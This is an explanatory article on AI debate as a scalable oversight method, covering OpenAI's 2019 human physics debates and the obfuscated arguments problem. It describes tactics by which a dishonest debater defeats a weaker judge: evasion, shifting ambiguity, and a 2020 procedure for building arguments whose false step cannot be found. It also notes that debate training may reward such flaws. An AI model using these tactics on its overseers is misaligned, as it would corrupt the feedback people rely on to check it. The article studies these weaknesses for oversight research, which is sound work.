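# Deliberately flawed arguments as a test of how often AI debate catches errors

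## How debate is meant to expose errors, and what a detection rate measures

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that people cannot check directly. Two systems argue over the answer to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which one is right. The winner receives a reward, which over many debates shapes how the systems answer. The method is part of scalable oversight, a field that looks for ways to give accurate feedback to systems that outperform their supervisors. Debate can work only if the judge usually rejects false answers. Researchers have tested this by asking people and models to defend false answers on purpose and counting how often the judge rejects them.

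### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, describes the original version of debate. Both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge, a human in the basic design, reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. Because one debater's win is the other's loss, neither gains by letting the other's mistake pass.

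Irving and colleagues illustrated debate with a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. If the debate stopped there, the judge would choose Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge had not thought of either point but did not need to, because each debater had a reason to raise whatever hurt the other's case. A complete answer would have to cover beaches, weather and every other destination, forming an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but the debate follows only one branch. Irving and colleagues argued that when both debaters are strong, one branch is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can get a fair idea of which of two Go professionals is better by watching them play one game.

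Long arguments need recursion, in which the debaters choose one disputed step and make it the subject of the next round. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below one million, and the judge can test a single number but cannot do the count. Alice gives a total and a count for the lower half of the range, which together imply a count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and the process repeats. After about twenty splits, a single number is left about which Alice has made a false claim, and the judge checks it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a less tidy case, in which a reviewer narrows a dispute over a large code change down to which version of a library runs in production. A human can look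 that up without understanding the rest of the code.

Debate rests on the hope that, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They regarded whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question. They did prove an idealized version, in which debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. A judge limited to fairly quick computations can then reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, a very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but perhaps only in an astronomical amount of time. Real debaters have limited computing power. In the prime example, the refutation depended on Bob knowing at each split which half was wrong, and a real debater might not know.

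### Debate as training

In the 2018 design, a model trains by debating a copy of itself. After training, it answers questions without a debate for the user to watch. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human participants at OpenAI, explained the reason in an interview with Filan (2021), the host of an AI safety podcast. A single transcript is evidence for the winning answer only if the losing side played reasonably and raised the relevant criticisms, and training is supposed to make that a safe assumption.

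*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment that trained one model in two roles, as a proposer that solves a mathematics problem and as a critic that attacks the solution. A weaker model with fixed weights judged each debate by voting eight times. If six votes went to the proposer, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. There were also penalties for length and bad formatting, but the main debate runs did not use the correct answer to calculate the reward. This kind of training strengthens whatever wins the judge's votes, which may be a sound objection or a learned flaw. A learned flaw is an error that appears in a model's arguments because training rewarded the model for winning.

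The debaters that matter are therefore the ones this training produces. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue from debate training that a system is safe to use. The developer first has to defend the claim that training came close to an equilibrium, a state in which neither debater could win more often by changing its strategy. A model that has only been prompted to debate gives no such assurance.

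### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

In the prime example, Bob is in a much worse position if he knows that Alice's total is wrong but cannot count either half. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported finding a problem of this sort through human debates on physics questions, and they called it the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument reaches a false conclusion through a few false steps that neither debater can locate, though both may know that the conclusion is false.

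Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Finding those primes is very hard, but fast tests show that they must exist. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors, arguing that there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two statements is false but can't say which, since that would be a step towards factoring the number. If the two sides keep dividing the range, they will nearly always end on a small claim that is true, and the judge will find nothing wrong with it.

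Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest debater could probably convince the judge that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They worried about arguments without such a giveaway, and they also described a general method for building them. An honest argument can be as long as an obfuscated one and depend on as many steps. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost always correct if it is obfuscated.

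The chance of catching a flawed argument depends heavily on how many of its steps are false. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, imagine a claim that counts as true if a majority of the published papers on a topic support it. A debater says that two thirds of them do. If there is no majority, the debater must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those cited as support. An opponent who checks one of the cited papers at random has a 25% chance of finding a false one, and ten independent checks raise that to about 94%. If the debater instead claims that only 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single misreported paper can overturn the result. One random check has a 2% chance of finding that paper, and the opponent may have to check all 50. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument has the same problem, usually with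 far more than 50 steps to check.

An argument can contain a hidden error without being obfuscated. Someone who slips a wrong sign into line 14 of a derivation knows where the error is, and a competent opponent can find it by working through the derivation. Recursion is well suited to exposing such planted errors. In the rules that Barnes described to Filan, a debater gives up a small part of the score for the right to choose the next step. A debater who has spotted a real error recovers those points by winning, while one who is bluffing keeps losing points and never finds an error. The rule does not help the honest debater against an obfuscated argument, because that debater has no idea which step to choose.

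A crafted flaw is an error that a person or model puts into an argument on instruction. The easiest kind to make is a planted error with a known location, such as a wrong sign. An instructed author can also write an obfuscated argument, but that takes a different kind of work, and a judge's success at catching wrong signs is weak evidence of how well the judge would handle obfuscation.

Rhetoric that distracts the judge is different from an obfuscated argument. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) analyzes stalling, in which a dishonest debater makes a plausible claim that takes many statements to disprove and the judge runs out of patience first. Extra time would solve this problem, because the honest debater knows the refutation and only lacks the rounds to deliver it. Extra time helps very little against an obfuscated argument, unless there is enough to check nearly every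 step. Barnes and Christiano similarly kept evasive answers and ambiguous wording apart from obfuscation, because they thought their rule changes dealt with evasion and ambiguity, but they had no fix for obfuscation. Researchers use the term "judge hacking" when a debater wins by exploiting the judge's weaknesses, such as a liking for long answers. A judge can fall for this even when the flaw in the argument is in plain view.

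### Two rates

The detection rate is the share of debates over false answers in which the judge rejects the answer. The false rejection rate is the same share for debates over correct answers. In an invented test of 200 debates, each about one proposed answer, the judge rejects the answer in 88 of the 100 debates where it is false and in 15 of the 100 where it is correct. The table compares this judge with another invented one, who rejects every answer without reading the debate.

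| | Careful judge | Judge who rejects everything |
|---|---|---|
| False answers rejected, of 100 | 88 | 100 |
| Correct answers rejected, of 100 | 15 | 100 |
| Detection rate | 88% | 100% |
| False rejection rate | 15% | 100% |

The useless judge scores higher on detection alone. Accuracy does not reliably fix this. If 90 of every 100 answers in a test were false, the judge who rejects everything would score 90%. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, avoided measuring judges by accuracy because it favors a judge who defaults to one verdict. Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, a single score computed from all four possible outcomes: false answers rejected or accepted, and correct answers rejected or accepted. The careful judge's coefficient is about 0.73.

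A more direct reason to measure both rates is that debate is meant to reward the proposer for giving correct answers. Suppose the proposer gets a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. With the careful judge, a correct answer wins 85% of the time and a false one 12%, so a proposer able to give either answer gets 0.73 more reward on average by giving the correct one. That difference equals the detection rate minus the false rejection rate. With the judge who rejects everything, the difference is zero, so training does not favour correct answers.

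Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is fine, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. This is true for the proposer, but in a game like the one Kenton and colleagues used, the critic gains whatever the proposer loses, so each false rejection also rewards a critic for a bad objection to a good answer. False rejections also make up a larger share of all rejections when most answers are correct. If only 100 answers in 1,000 are false, the careful judge rejects 88 of those and 135 of the correct ones, so about six in ten of the rejections are mistakes.

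The two rates can vary separately only when a debate concerns one answer. In the original format, one debater defends the correct answer and the other defends a wrong one, so a verdict for the wrong side both misses an error and rejects a correct answer. The two rates then always add up to 100%, and the honest debater's share of wins determines both.

Theorists make the same distinction under other names. A debate protocol is sound if an honest opponent can defeat a false claim, and complete if an honest debater can defend a true one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept some loss of completeness in their protocol. It rejects correct arguments whose conclusions would change if the probabilities of individual steps changed slightly, because it cannot distinguish them from false arguments with the same structure.

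### Whose flaws the rate describes

A detection rate is specific to the set of flaws it was measured on, and in a test those flaws come from an author who was given a wrong answer and told to defend it. Irving and colleagues recommended this setup for early experiments, with one debater named in advance as honest and the other as the liar, partly because people might otherwise tell the truth out of habit. In the training they proposed, each debater instead picks its own answer, and both may pick the same one. A debater then gives a false answer when the model is mistaken or when similar answers have won before.

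Irving and colleagues wrote that such an experiment would show honesty to be the best strategy if the honest debater won against any liar. But an experiment tests only the liars whom the experimenters recruited or prompted, using the tricks that occurred to them in the time they had. In the discussion under the 2020 post, Barnes raised the possibility that models could use obfuscated arguments well while people are not naturally good at them. Filan suggested to her that if people can break a set of rules, a capable AI presumably can too, and asked what follows if people try and fail. Barnes did not expect strong assurance from such a failure, and hoped for principled arguments that would rule out whole classes of strategy.

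The rate measured in a test could be too high or too low. The honest side often lacks training as well, and a critic with long practice at finding errors might catch what an untrained one misses. Running more debates does not settle which way the rate is off. With 88 rejections in 100, sampling error leaves a range of roughly 80% to 93%. A thousand more debates by the same sort of author would narrow that range, but only for that sort of author, because the rate can change if the mix of flaws changes. The 88% is a poor guide to trained debaters unless the flaws that people and models make on instruction resemble the ones that debaters trained to win would find, and that resemblance has to be established.

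## The human debates on physics questions, 2019

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI had people stand in for the two AI systems and debate physics puzzles. Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the 2018 proposal, had hired Barnes to run these experiments, as he told Filan in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022). Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain the reasoning behind them in *Writeup*. If a layperson pays a physicist according to how good the answers look, the physicist has an incentive to give lazy or wrong answers. Rules that let laypeople get correct answers from human experts might also help to train AI systems that know more than their supervisors. If nobody can find such rules for people, training those systems on open-ended tasks will probably be hard too.

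### Questions, debaters and judges

Each debate had two debaters who understood the problem and a judge who did not. One debater argued honestly for the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. The judge knew that exactly one of them was trying to be honest, and had at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time.

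The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that take careful thought but little mathematics. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team had also tried debates about a text that only the debaters could read in full, but it chose physics partly because the judge has to deal with unfamiliar concepts.

A good question was one that attentive judges often got wrong, that debaters reliably got right, and that no single argument could settle. The debaters also had to know why the answer was right. A question about slinkies failed because videos clearly show how a slinky behaves, but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation. Other questions failed when someone tried to build the dishonest case and found that the wording allowed a reasonable defence of the "wrong" answer. Any test that uses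 deliberately flawed arguments runs this risk, and a judge who accepts such an answer has not really missed an error. Because the questions were selected this way, a success rate on them would describe hard cases rather than typical ones.

### Why the team gave up on baselines

The team originally planned a conventional experiment. Debaters would take turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and many workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, would read the transcripts and give verdicts. The team would then compare the workers' accuracy with two baselines. The easier one to beat was the accuracy of judges who had read nothing about the question, and the harder one was their accuracy after reading a single explanation, which could support either the correct answer or an incorrect one.

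The workers rushed, even when the team screened them for ability. Barnes and colleagues then brought in better judges and let them interact with the debaters. The debates did not work reliably even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. After this, the team stopped asking whether debate helped a little and looked for rules that gave honesty a clear, systematic advantage. A debate format can beat a baseline and still leave lying worthwhile. If judges are right 55% of the time without a debate and 65% with one, the dishonest debater still wins more than a third of the debates.

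The higher standard was also quicker to test. With the usual statistical thresholds, it takes roughly 1,500 verdicts under each condition to tell an accuracy of 65% from one of 60%. But four wrong verdicts in the first ten debates make a true accuracy of 90% very unlikely, because a procedure that accurate would get four or more wrong in only about one of every 80 sets of ten. Later researchers went back to comparing debate with baselines. *Empirical Progress on Debate* compares human debates with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that has an even chance of being wrong.

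From then on, the team repeatedly ran debates, and when the honest side lost, it tried to state the problem precisely and changed the rules to remove it. If the rules held up, the team planned to test them further with more debates, harder questions, outside attackers and perhaps a bounty. In late 2019 the team still found failures so easily that it relied mostly on its own members as debaters and judges.

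The loop is good at finding flaws in the rules, but a success is harder to interpret because it covers only the tricks people tried. The loop is also a poor way to measure a detection rate, because the rules keep changing and verdicts under the old rules are only weak evidence of how well the new ones work.

### Evasion and control of the framing

In the early debates, the two sides exchanged messages. The honest debater needed to point to the flaw and keep the discussion there until the judge could see it, but dishonest debaters often prevented this by not answering. In a debate about icebergs, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater did not want to answer, so they pretended not to understand what varying density meant and asked a new question. Judges lost track of which objections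 the debaters had dealt with, and many debates turned into two people repeating their most persuasive point in slightly different words.

A more attentive judge would not fully solve this. Barnes gave Filan the example of someone listening to two physicists discuss a problem the listener does not understand at all. Each physicist alleges a flaw in the other's argument, and the listener cannot tell which allegation to pursue, but the physicists can. The team therefore introduced recursion, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

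Irving later told Filan that judges also need to speak during a debate, asking clarifying questions and saying what they currently think in case they have misunderstood something. This seems sensible, but the hour-long debates of 2019 already allowed some interaction, and judges still made mistakes.

Dishonest debaters also won by controlling how the judge approached the problem. They broke the question down in a misleading way and then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer within that breakdown. An opponent who checks such claims one at a time finds nothing wrong, because the mistake is in the breakdown. Debates seemed to go especially badly when the dishonest debater set out a compelling case and the honest one could only attack it.

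The team responded by making the two roles symmetrical. In each round, both debaters wrote an argument of two to four claims at the same time, within a limit of 250 characters, and then wrote objections to each other's argument. A debater could concede an objection or contest it. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which contested objection became the subject of the next round. Barnes and Christiano's 2020 rules added a remedy for true claims with a misleading implication. Each round also includes the question of which answer that round's claims really support, and the honest debater can make that question the subject of the next round.

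### Displacement in two senses

Recursion gave dishonest debaters a new way to exploit ambiguity, because a judge who concentrates on one small piece of an argument may not notice that a debater used the same words differently elsewhere. Barnes and colleagues give the example of a debater who claims that there are five primes up to 10, because there are three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. There are actually four (2, 3, 5 and 7). If "between" includes 5, both counts are correct but the argument counts 5 twice, and if it doesn't, the second count is wrong. The debater can defend whichever step the judge is examining by choosing the meaning that makes that step correct.

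The team encountered the same trick in its iceberg debates. An iceberg with an air bubble inside it floats in a tub that is full to the brim. In *Icebergs in Baths*, a physics forum thread, neorich reports the book's answer that the tub stays exactly full when the ice melts. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, and the air weighs almost nothing, so the melted ice takes up exactly the space the iceberg had pushed aside.

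The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. An example with invented numbers shows the error. The ice weighs 900 grams, and the bubble takes up 500 cubic centimetres, all below the waterline. The iceberg must displace 900 cubic centimetres of water to float, both before and after the air escapes. Ice fills 400 cubic centimetres of that space before the air escapes and all 900 afterwards.

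| Meaning of "the iceberg's displacement" | Before the air escapes | After the air escapes | Does it increase? | Would an increase make the tub overflow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice and air below the waterline | 900 cm³ | 900 cm³ | No | Yes |
| Ice alone below the waterline | 400 cm³ | 900 cm³ | Yes | No |

The dishonest argument works only if the last two columns are both "yes", and neither meaning makes them both "yes". If the honest debater disputes that the displacement increases, the dishonest one says the word referred to the ice alone. If the honest debater disputes that the water spills over, the dishonest one switches to ice and air together. The honest debater can try to explain the switch in the few words available, but in practice this did not work reliably. The judge cannot punish every ambiguous statement, because honest debaters make them too.

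Barnes and colleagues found other ambiguities in the same puzzle. "Weight" can mean the force with which the iceberg presses down or its mass multiplied by gravity, and the two differ slightly because the surrounding air buoys the iceberg up. That difference also misled neorich, who argued that the water level must fall because the air in the bubble has weight and escapes when the ice melts. But the bubble also makes the iceberg displace more outside air, and at normal pressure that air weighs as much as the air in the bubble, so the two effects cancel. Neorich believed the argument and had not been told to defend a wrong answer, but a dishonest debater could have used it unchanged.

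### Cross-examining an earlier copy

Barnes first thought of making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but there were far too many possible lines of argument. Chelsea Voss suggested the solution in a conversation, which was to question an earlier version of the debater that has not seen what happened next. This is easy with an AI debater, because the developer can save a copy of the model when it makes a statement. The opponent questions that copy later, and the judge sees the answer. The team called this cross-examination.

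In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks the saved copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the ice and the air or only the ice. If the copy answers "only the ice", the honest debater accepts that the displacement increases but points out that the water need not spill over. If the copy answers "the ice and the air", the honest debater disputes the increase, because the escaping air does not sink lower with the ice. The copy cannot choose the convenient meaning because it has no information about which claim the honest debater will attack.

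The dishonest debater could answer at random. The rules allowed roughly ten questions, and the honest debater could choose which answers to show the judge. Ten random answers would all agree only about once in 500 attempts, so the honest debater would almost always have a contradiction to show. The copy might instead refuse to choose either meaning. Barnes and colleagues hoped that the honest debater could then rephrase the question and, if that failed, quote the refusals as evidence of evasion, but they were less sure of this.

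They found cross-examination promising in several practical examples but did not report how often it changed a verdict. They also had a theoretical result that cross-examination lets ideal debaters with unlimited computing power lead a judge to correct answers on problems in NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and is widely believed to be larger.

People cannot be copied, so the team needed other ways to run cross-examination. In one version, a debater who got an unexpected answer could return to the point where the disputed phrase first appeared and replay the debate from there. This required good faith from both sides, because a losing debater could otherwise keep going back forever. In another version, which the team had not yet tried, each debater had a partner who left the room, later read the debate only up to the disputed statement, and answered the question without knowing what came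 after. A dishonest debater who agrees to play in good faith is a weaker opponent than a model trained to win by any means the rules allow, so human debates under the first version could make cross-examination look more effective than it is.

Cross-examination might also make training unstable. It rewards a debater for being unpredictable to the copy of itself on the other side while staying consistent with its own saved copies, and Barnes and colleagues suspected that this game has no equilibrium. If they are right, that would also be a serious problem for a safety case like the one Buhl and colleagues sketched in 2025, which depends on training coming close to an equilibrium.

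### The Bernoulli case

None of these rules helped in a debate about water squirting from two pipes. Barnes was playing both sides. She believed that without friction the water from both pipes must squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could use the difference to build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side had to argue that one pipe squirts further, and she built its case on Bernoulli's principle, a standard result about moving fluids:

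1. If no energy is lost and the height stays the same, pressure is lower where the fluid moves faster.
2. Applied to this puzzle, the principle suggests that the pressure is higher in one pipe than in the other.
3. Higher pressure makes water squirt further.
4. Water from the pipe with the higher pressure therefore squirts further.

Barnes was fairly sure that this was wrong, because a sound argument for the dishonest answer would have to involve friction or some other loss of energy, and Bernoulli's principle assumes that there is none. The principle is correct, so the mistake had to be in how she had applied it, but she could not say which step was wrong.

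Barnes and colleagues do not describe any plan to hide the error. Barnes had to defend an answer that she believed was false, and a well-known principle seemed to support it. She did not know where the mistake was, so she could not have chosen where to put it. The case does not fit the idea of a crafted flaw well, because nobody designed the error. A debater trained to win could arrive at similar arguments in the same way, since training would reward any argument that the opponent failed to refute, whether or not the debater understood why it worked. One debate is not enough to show how often this would happen. The following year, Barnes and Christiano described a general method for constructing such arguments on purpose.

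Because one person played both sides, a difference in knowledge of physics cannot explain why the honest side missed a flaw. The arrangement also resembles the self-play training that Irving and colleagues proposed more closely than a debate between two people would. Two copies of a model might still think about different things during a debate, each focusing on its own case. Barnes told Filan that the copies would therefore share activations, the intermediate results of the model's computation, so that each could anticipate the other's answers.

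Cross-examination works because the debater knows what the opponent will say, but that knowledge was no use against the Bernoulli argument. Barnes already knew exactly what the dishonest side meant by every word. Its answers would have been clear and consistent, but they would have given her no reason to attack one step before another.

This ignorance favoured the dishonest side, because the 2019 rules required the judge to treat an argument as correct if the opposing debater could not show a flaw in it. Barnes told Filan that the team worried about dishonest debaters forcing draws as much as about them winning, because a method that keeps ending in draws is useless.

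The honest side might have won this debate anyway by presenting the perpetual motion argument, which is short and compelling. But the team wanted judges to settle debates by checking one small claim, because weighing two large arguments against each other is unlikely to work in fields the judge does not understand.

Barnes and colleagues gave a more general version of the problem, in which the debaters can count objects exactly over short ranges but can only estimate the count over long ones. Suppose the dishonest debater overstates the total by 8 and spreads the excess evenly whenever the debate splits the range in half. After the first split, the count for each half is about 4 too high. The honest debater's rough estimate can't detect an error that small, so the honest debater has to guess which half to pursue. After ten splits there are 1,024 short ranges, and at most 8 of them contain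 an error of one or more, so the honest debater reaches one of these less than 1% of the time.

The Bernoulli case is weaker evidence than this calculation might suggest. Nobody showed that anyone except Barnes would struggle to find its flaw, and a specialist in fluid mechanics might have found it in minutes. Better debaters would find the flaws in more arguments of this kind, but they could also build harder ones, and the experiments did not show which effect is larger. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that debaters can produce such arguments in general, although she was pessimistic.

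### The 90% target

Barnes and colleagues reported neither a detection rate for the 2019 debates nor the verdict counts needed to calculate one. Barnes and Christiano did not report a detection rate in 2020 either. The 90% figure was a target, and during 2019 the team became increasingly convinced that its current procedure would not reach it. Every debate set a correct answer against a wrong one, so reaching the target would have meant a detection rate above 90% and a false rejection rate below 10%.

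In principle a much lower success rate would be enough, since Barnes and colleagues note that honesty is the best strategy as long as the judge prefers it more than half the time against every dishonest strategy. But if honest debaters win only 55% of the time against known tricks, a slightly better trick could make dishonesty the winning strategy. A success rate above 90% gives a larger margin of safety against tricks that nobody has tried.

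Two features of the design would have made any measured rate hard to apply to trained models. First, judges could assume that one debater was completely honest, whereas in training both might be wrong. Barnes and colleagues thought this assumption would not change the best strategy, but they worried that a model might never learn honesty unless judges also rewarded it for becoming less dishonest. Second, when paid workers again gave poor verdicts in the later debates, Barnes and Christiano accepted only people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. A rate measured with these judges would apply to careful people who know little physics.

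Even 20 correct verdicts in 20 debates would have left real doubt about whether a procedure had passed, because a procedure with a true accuracy of exactly 90% produces such a run about 12% of the time. Barnes and colleagues also thought it would be very hard to become confident that a debate format would hold up against debaters more skilled than humans.

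## A general method for building arguments that cannot be refuted step by step, 2020

Barnes found the Bernoulli argument by accident while defending a wrong answer. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano published a procedure for producing such arguments deliberately. The flaw is still crafted, but a debater who follows the procedure does not need to know where the error is, unlike someone who plants a wrong sign.

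### The procedure

The debater starts with an answer to defend, which may be true or false, and then takes these steps:

1. Find a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong.
2. Check that the subclaim is substantial. If it is false but everyone assumes it is true, it should help to support the answer.
3. Check that it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
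4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.
5. Defend each of those two claims in the same way, and keep going.

The 50% matters because it keeps the opponent from knowing which step to attack. If the answer is false, the subclaim and the implication can't both be true. An opponent who is 90% sure of the subclaim should attack the implication, and will be right nine times out of ten. At 50%, the opponent can only guess.

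The subclaim has to be substantial because the dishonest debater will use it later. An opponent who attacks the implication has to grant the subclaim for the sake of argument. If the subclaim is false, the dishonest debater can then build on it without defending it. After many repetitions, the dishonest debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to make a false claim easy to defend.

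### Exactly one false statement

Barnes and Christiano worked through an example in formal logic. A dishonest debater wants to prove F, which is false. The debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and claims both A and "if A, then F". An if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, "if A, then F" is false exactly when A is true. Exactly one of the two claims is therefore false, but an opponent who does not know whether A is true cannot tell which.

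The debater then supports A with another uncertain statement, B, and supports the implication with a third, C. This gives four claims:

- **1.1:** If B, then A.
- **1.2:** If 1.1 is true, then A.
- **2.1:** If C, then "if A, then F".
- **2.2:** If 2.1 is true, then "if A, then F".

Claims 1.1 and 1.2 together prove A, and claims 2.1 and 2.2 together prove that A implies F. The table covers every combination of A, B and C, with F false throughout.

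| A | B | C | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Either | True | True | True | **False** | True |
| True | Either | False | True | True | True | **False** |
| False | True | Either | **False** | True | True | True |
| False | False | Either | True | **False** | True | True |

Each row has one false claim. If A, B and C are independent and each has a 50% chance of being true, then each of the four claims is false a quarter of the time.

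The same thing happens at any depth. Claim 1.1 is equivalent to "A is true or B is false", and claim 1.2 is equivalent to "A is true or B is true". If A is true, both hold, so splitting a true claim never introduces an error. If A is false, exactly one fails, and B determines which, so splitting a false claim passes the error to only one part.

This is easier in logic than in a real debate, because any uncertain statement can serve as B. In a debate about icebergs, the judge would want to know how B relates to icebergs. The informal procedure therefore requires subclaims that are relevant and sound honest, and Barnes and Christiano did not prove that a debater can always find them.

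### Searching for the false leaf

An opponent could check all four claims in the logic example, so hiding the error takes many more claims. The claims at the ends of the branches are called leaves. Splitting every claim in two for five rounds gives 32 leaves, only one of which is false. If a debate follows one branch, picked at random at each split, it has a 1/32 chance (about 3%) of reaching the false leaf.

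A judge with more time could check several leaves. If the judge picks m of the 32 at random, the chance of finding the false one is m/32. The last column of the table is for a judge who initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be honest (no false leaves) or obfuscated (one false leaf).

| Leaves checked | Chance of finding the false leaf in an obfuscated argument | Judge's confidence that the argument is honest if every checked leaf is true |
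|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 51% |
| 8 | 25% | 57% |
| 16 | 50% | 67% |
| 24 | 75% | 80% |
| 29 | 91% | 91% |
| 32 | 100% | 100% |

After checking half of the argument and finding nothing wrong, the judge is only 67% confident in it. The judge needs 29 checks to get above 90%.

The dishonest debater can make the error harder to find with very little work. Each extra level of splitting doubles the number of leaves, but if the debate opens only one branch per round, the debater has to write only one new split each time. Twenty rounds are enough to hide the error among more than a million leaves.

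This can work even against an opponent who usually identifies the faulty side. An opponent who picks the faulty side 90% of the time at every split will reach the false leaf in 59% of debates with five splits, but only 12% of debates with twenty.

The detection rate in a test that uses deliberately flawed arguments depends on the mix of flaws. Suppose opponents catch every planted error but only 3% of obfuscated arguments. A test with 95 planted errors and 5 obfuscated arguments would give a detection rate of about 95%. If training then taught debaters to use only obfuscated arguments, the rate would drop to 3% with the same judge and rules.

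Checking nearly every leaf would also defeat the purpose of debate. Barnes and Christiano point out that if there is enough time for that, both debaters can write out their entire arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human can check them for flaws. A commenter on their post similarly suggested that each debater write a detailed argument at the start for the opponent to quote from. The reply was that this works only when the argument is short enough to write down. Debaters with realistic computing power would then be limited to MA, a class of problems whose answers have fairly short proofs that a quick randomized procedure can check. The 2018 result had raised hopes for PSPACE, which most researchers believe is much larger.

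### Where the RSA-2048 illustration falls short

In the RSA-2048 illustration, the dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater responds with a test showing that the number is composite and a proof that the test is correct. The dishonest debater cannot find a mistake in the proof, but can still claim that it contains an error too hard to locate, which is the same complaint the honest debater makes about the dishonest debater's argument.

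Taken literally, the illustration has a flaw at the first split. RSA-2048 is the product of two different primes, so one is below its square root and the other is above it. There must be a factor above X if X is at or below the square root, and a factor below X otherwise, so the honest debater can work out which of the two claims to attack. The difficulty begins only at the next split, when the dishonest debater divides a range that contains one factor whose location is unknown.

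The illustration works better if the dishonest debater starts by claiming that there is no prime factor below the square root. The dishonest debater then splits this into two claims, that there is none below X and that there is none between X and the square root. This time the honest debater cannot tell which of the two is false. The 2020 rules let the honest debater express this precisely, by giving the first claim a 50% chance of being true and the second a 0% chance if the first is true. But to attack the second claim, the honest debater has to search between X and the square root, and that search will find nothing if the factor is below X.

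Even after this repair, the honest debater can point out that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. Failing to find an error in the proof is good evidence that there isn't one, whereas failing to find the factors is very weak evidence that they don't exist. Barnes told Filan that the proof would not be very long, and a commenter on the 2020 post asked why the judge could not verify every step of it. The judge probably could for this proof, but the more worrying cases are those in which the honest argument is also too long to check. Barnes and Christiano noted that people have believed some incorrect mathematical proofs for years.

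### The argument trees

As more realistic examples, Barnes and Christiano published dishonest argument trees for three physics questions, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each tree has the original question at the top and subquestions below it, each with an honest and a dishonest answer. The dishonest answers to the subquestions should together imply the dishonest answer above them. In one tree, for example, answering "yes" to two subquestions should imply that the answer to the main question is "It speeds up".

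The flaw is either a dishonest answer that is obviously worse than the honest alternative or a set of answers that does not imply the answer above it. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw except to look at every node. At every early split, it was unclear which half of the tree contained the flaw.

They also published two partial honest trees for comparison. Each had about 30 nodes, with less than half of the tree expanded. The two debaters hardly disagreed at the leaves. At their furthest apart, one gave a statement a probability of about 100% and the other gave it 96%.

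A gap of four percentage points can still decide the debate, because small doubts add up when an argument needs all of its steps. If each step has an independent 4% chance of being wrong, a 17-step argument is about as likely to be wrong as right. A dishonest debater can therefore grant that every step of an honest argument is very probably correct and still reject the conclusion. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument with 32 leaves is in much the same position, because each leaf has a 31/32 (about 97%) chance of being true. A commenter noticed that in the tree about the ball, the honest debater's probabilities were the same as those of someone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

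The judge has to decide between these probabilities, and the scoring rule affects how hard that is. If the debater with the better answer simply won, debaters would benefit from overconfidence. For a statement with a 98% chance of being true, a debater who claimed 99.99% would win 98% of the time against one who claimed 98%. The 2020 rules instead used a scoring rule that gives debaters the best average score when they state their real probabilities.

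That rule requires the judge to be very confident. Suppose each debater's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever turns out to be true. If the honest debater gives a true statement a probability of 99.9% and the dishonest debater gives it 96%, the judge has to be about 98.9% sure of the statement before the honest debater has the higher expected score. A careful judge who was 98% sure would side with the dishonest debater. Barnes and Christiano noted that judges often needed to be at least 99% confident to favor the honest side at a leaf, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

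The honest tree for a question called "Three bergs" also had a weak spot. It had more than 20 nodes even though only one branch had reached a leaf. The author thought the honest side would probably lose if the debate reached node 9, because they had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotes could support it. The honest debater would have had to rebuild that part to cover all the forces on the iceberg, including the slight buoyancy from the surrounding air. Long honest arguments can fail because of poor preparation, and each such failure adds to the false rejection rate.

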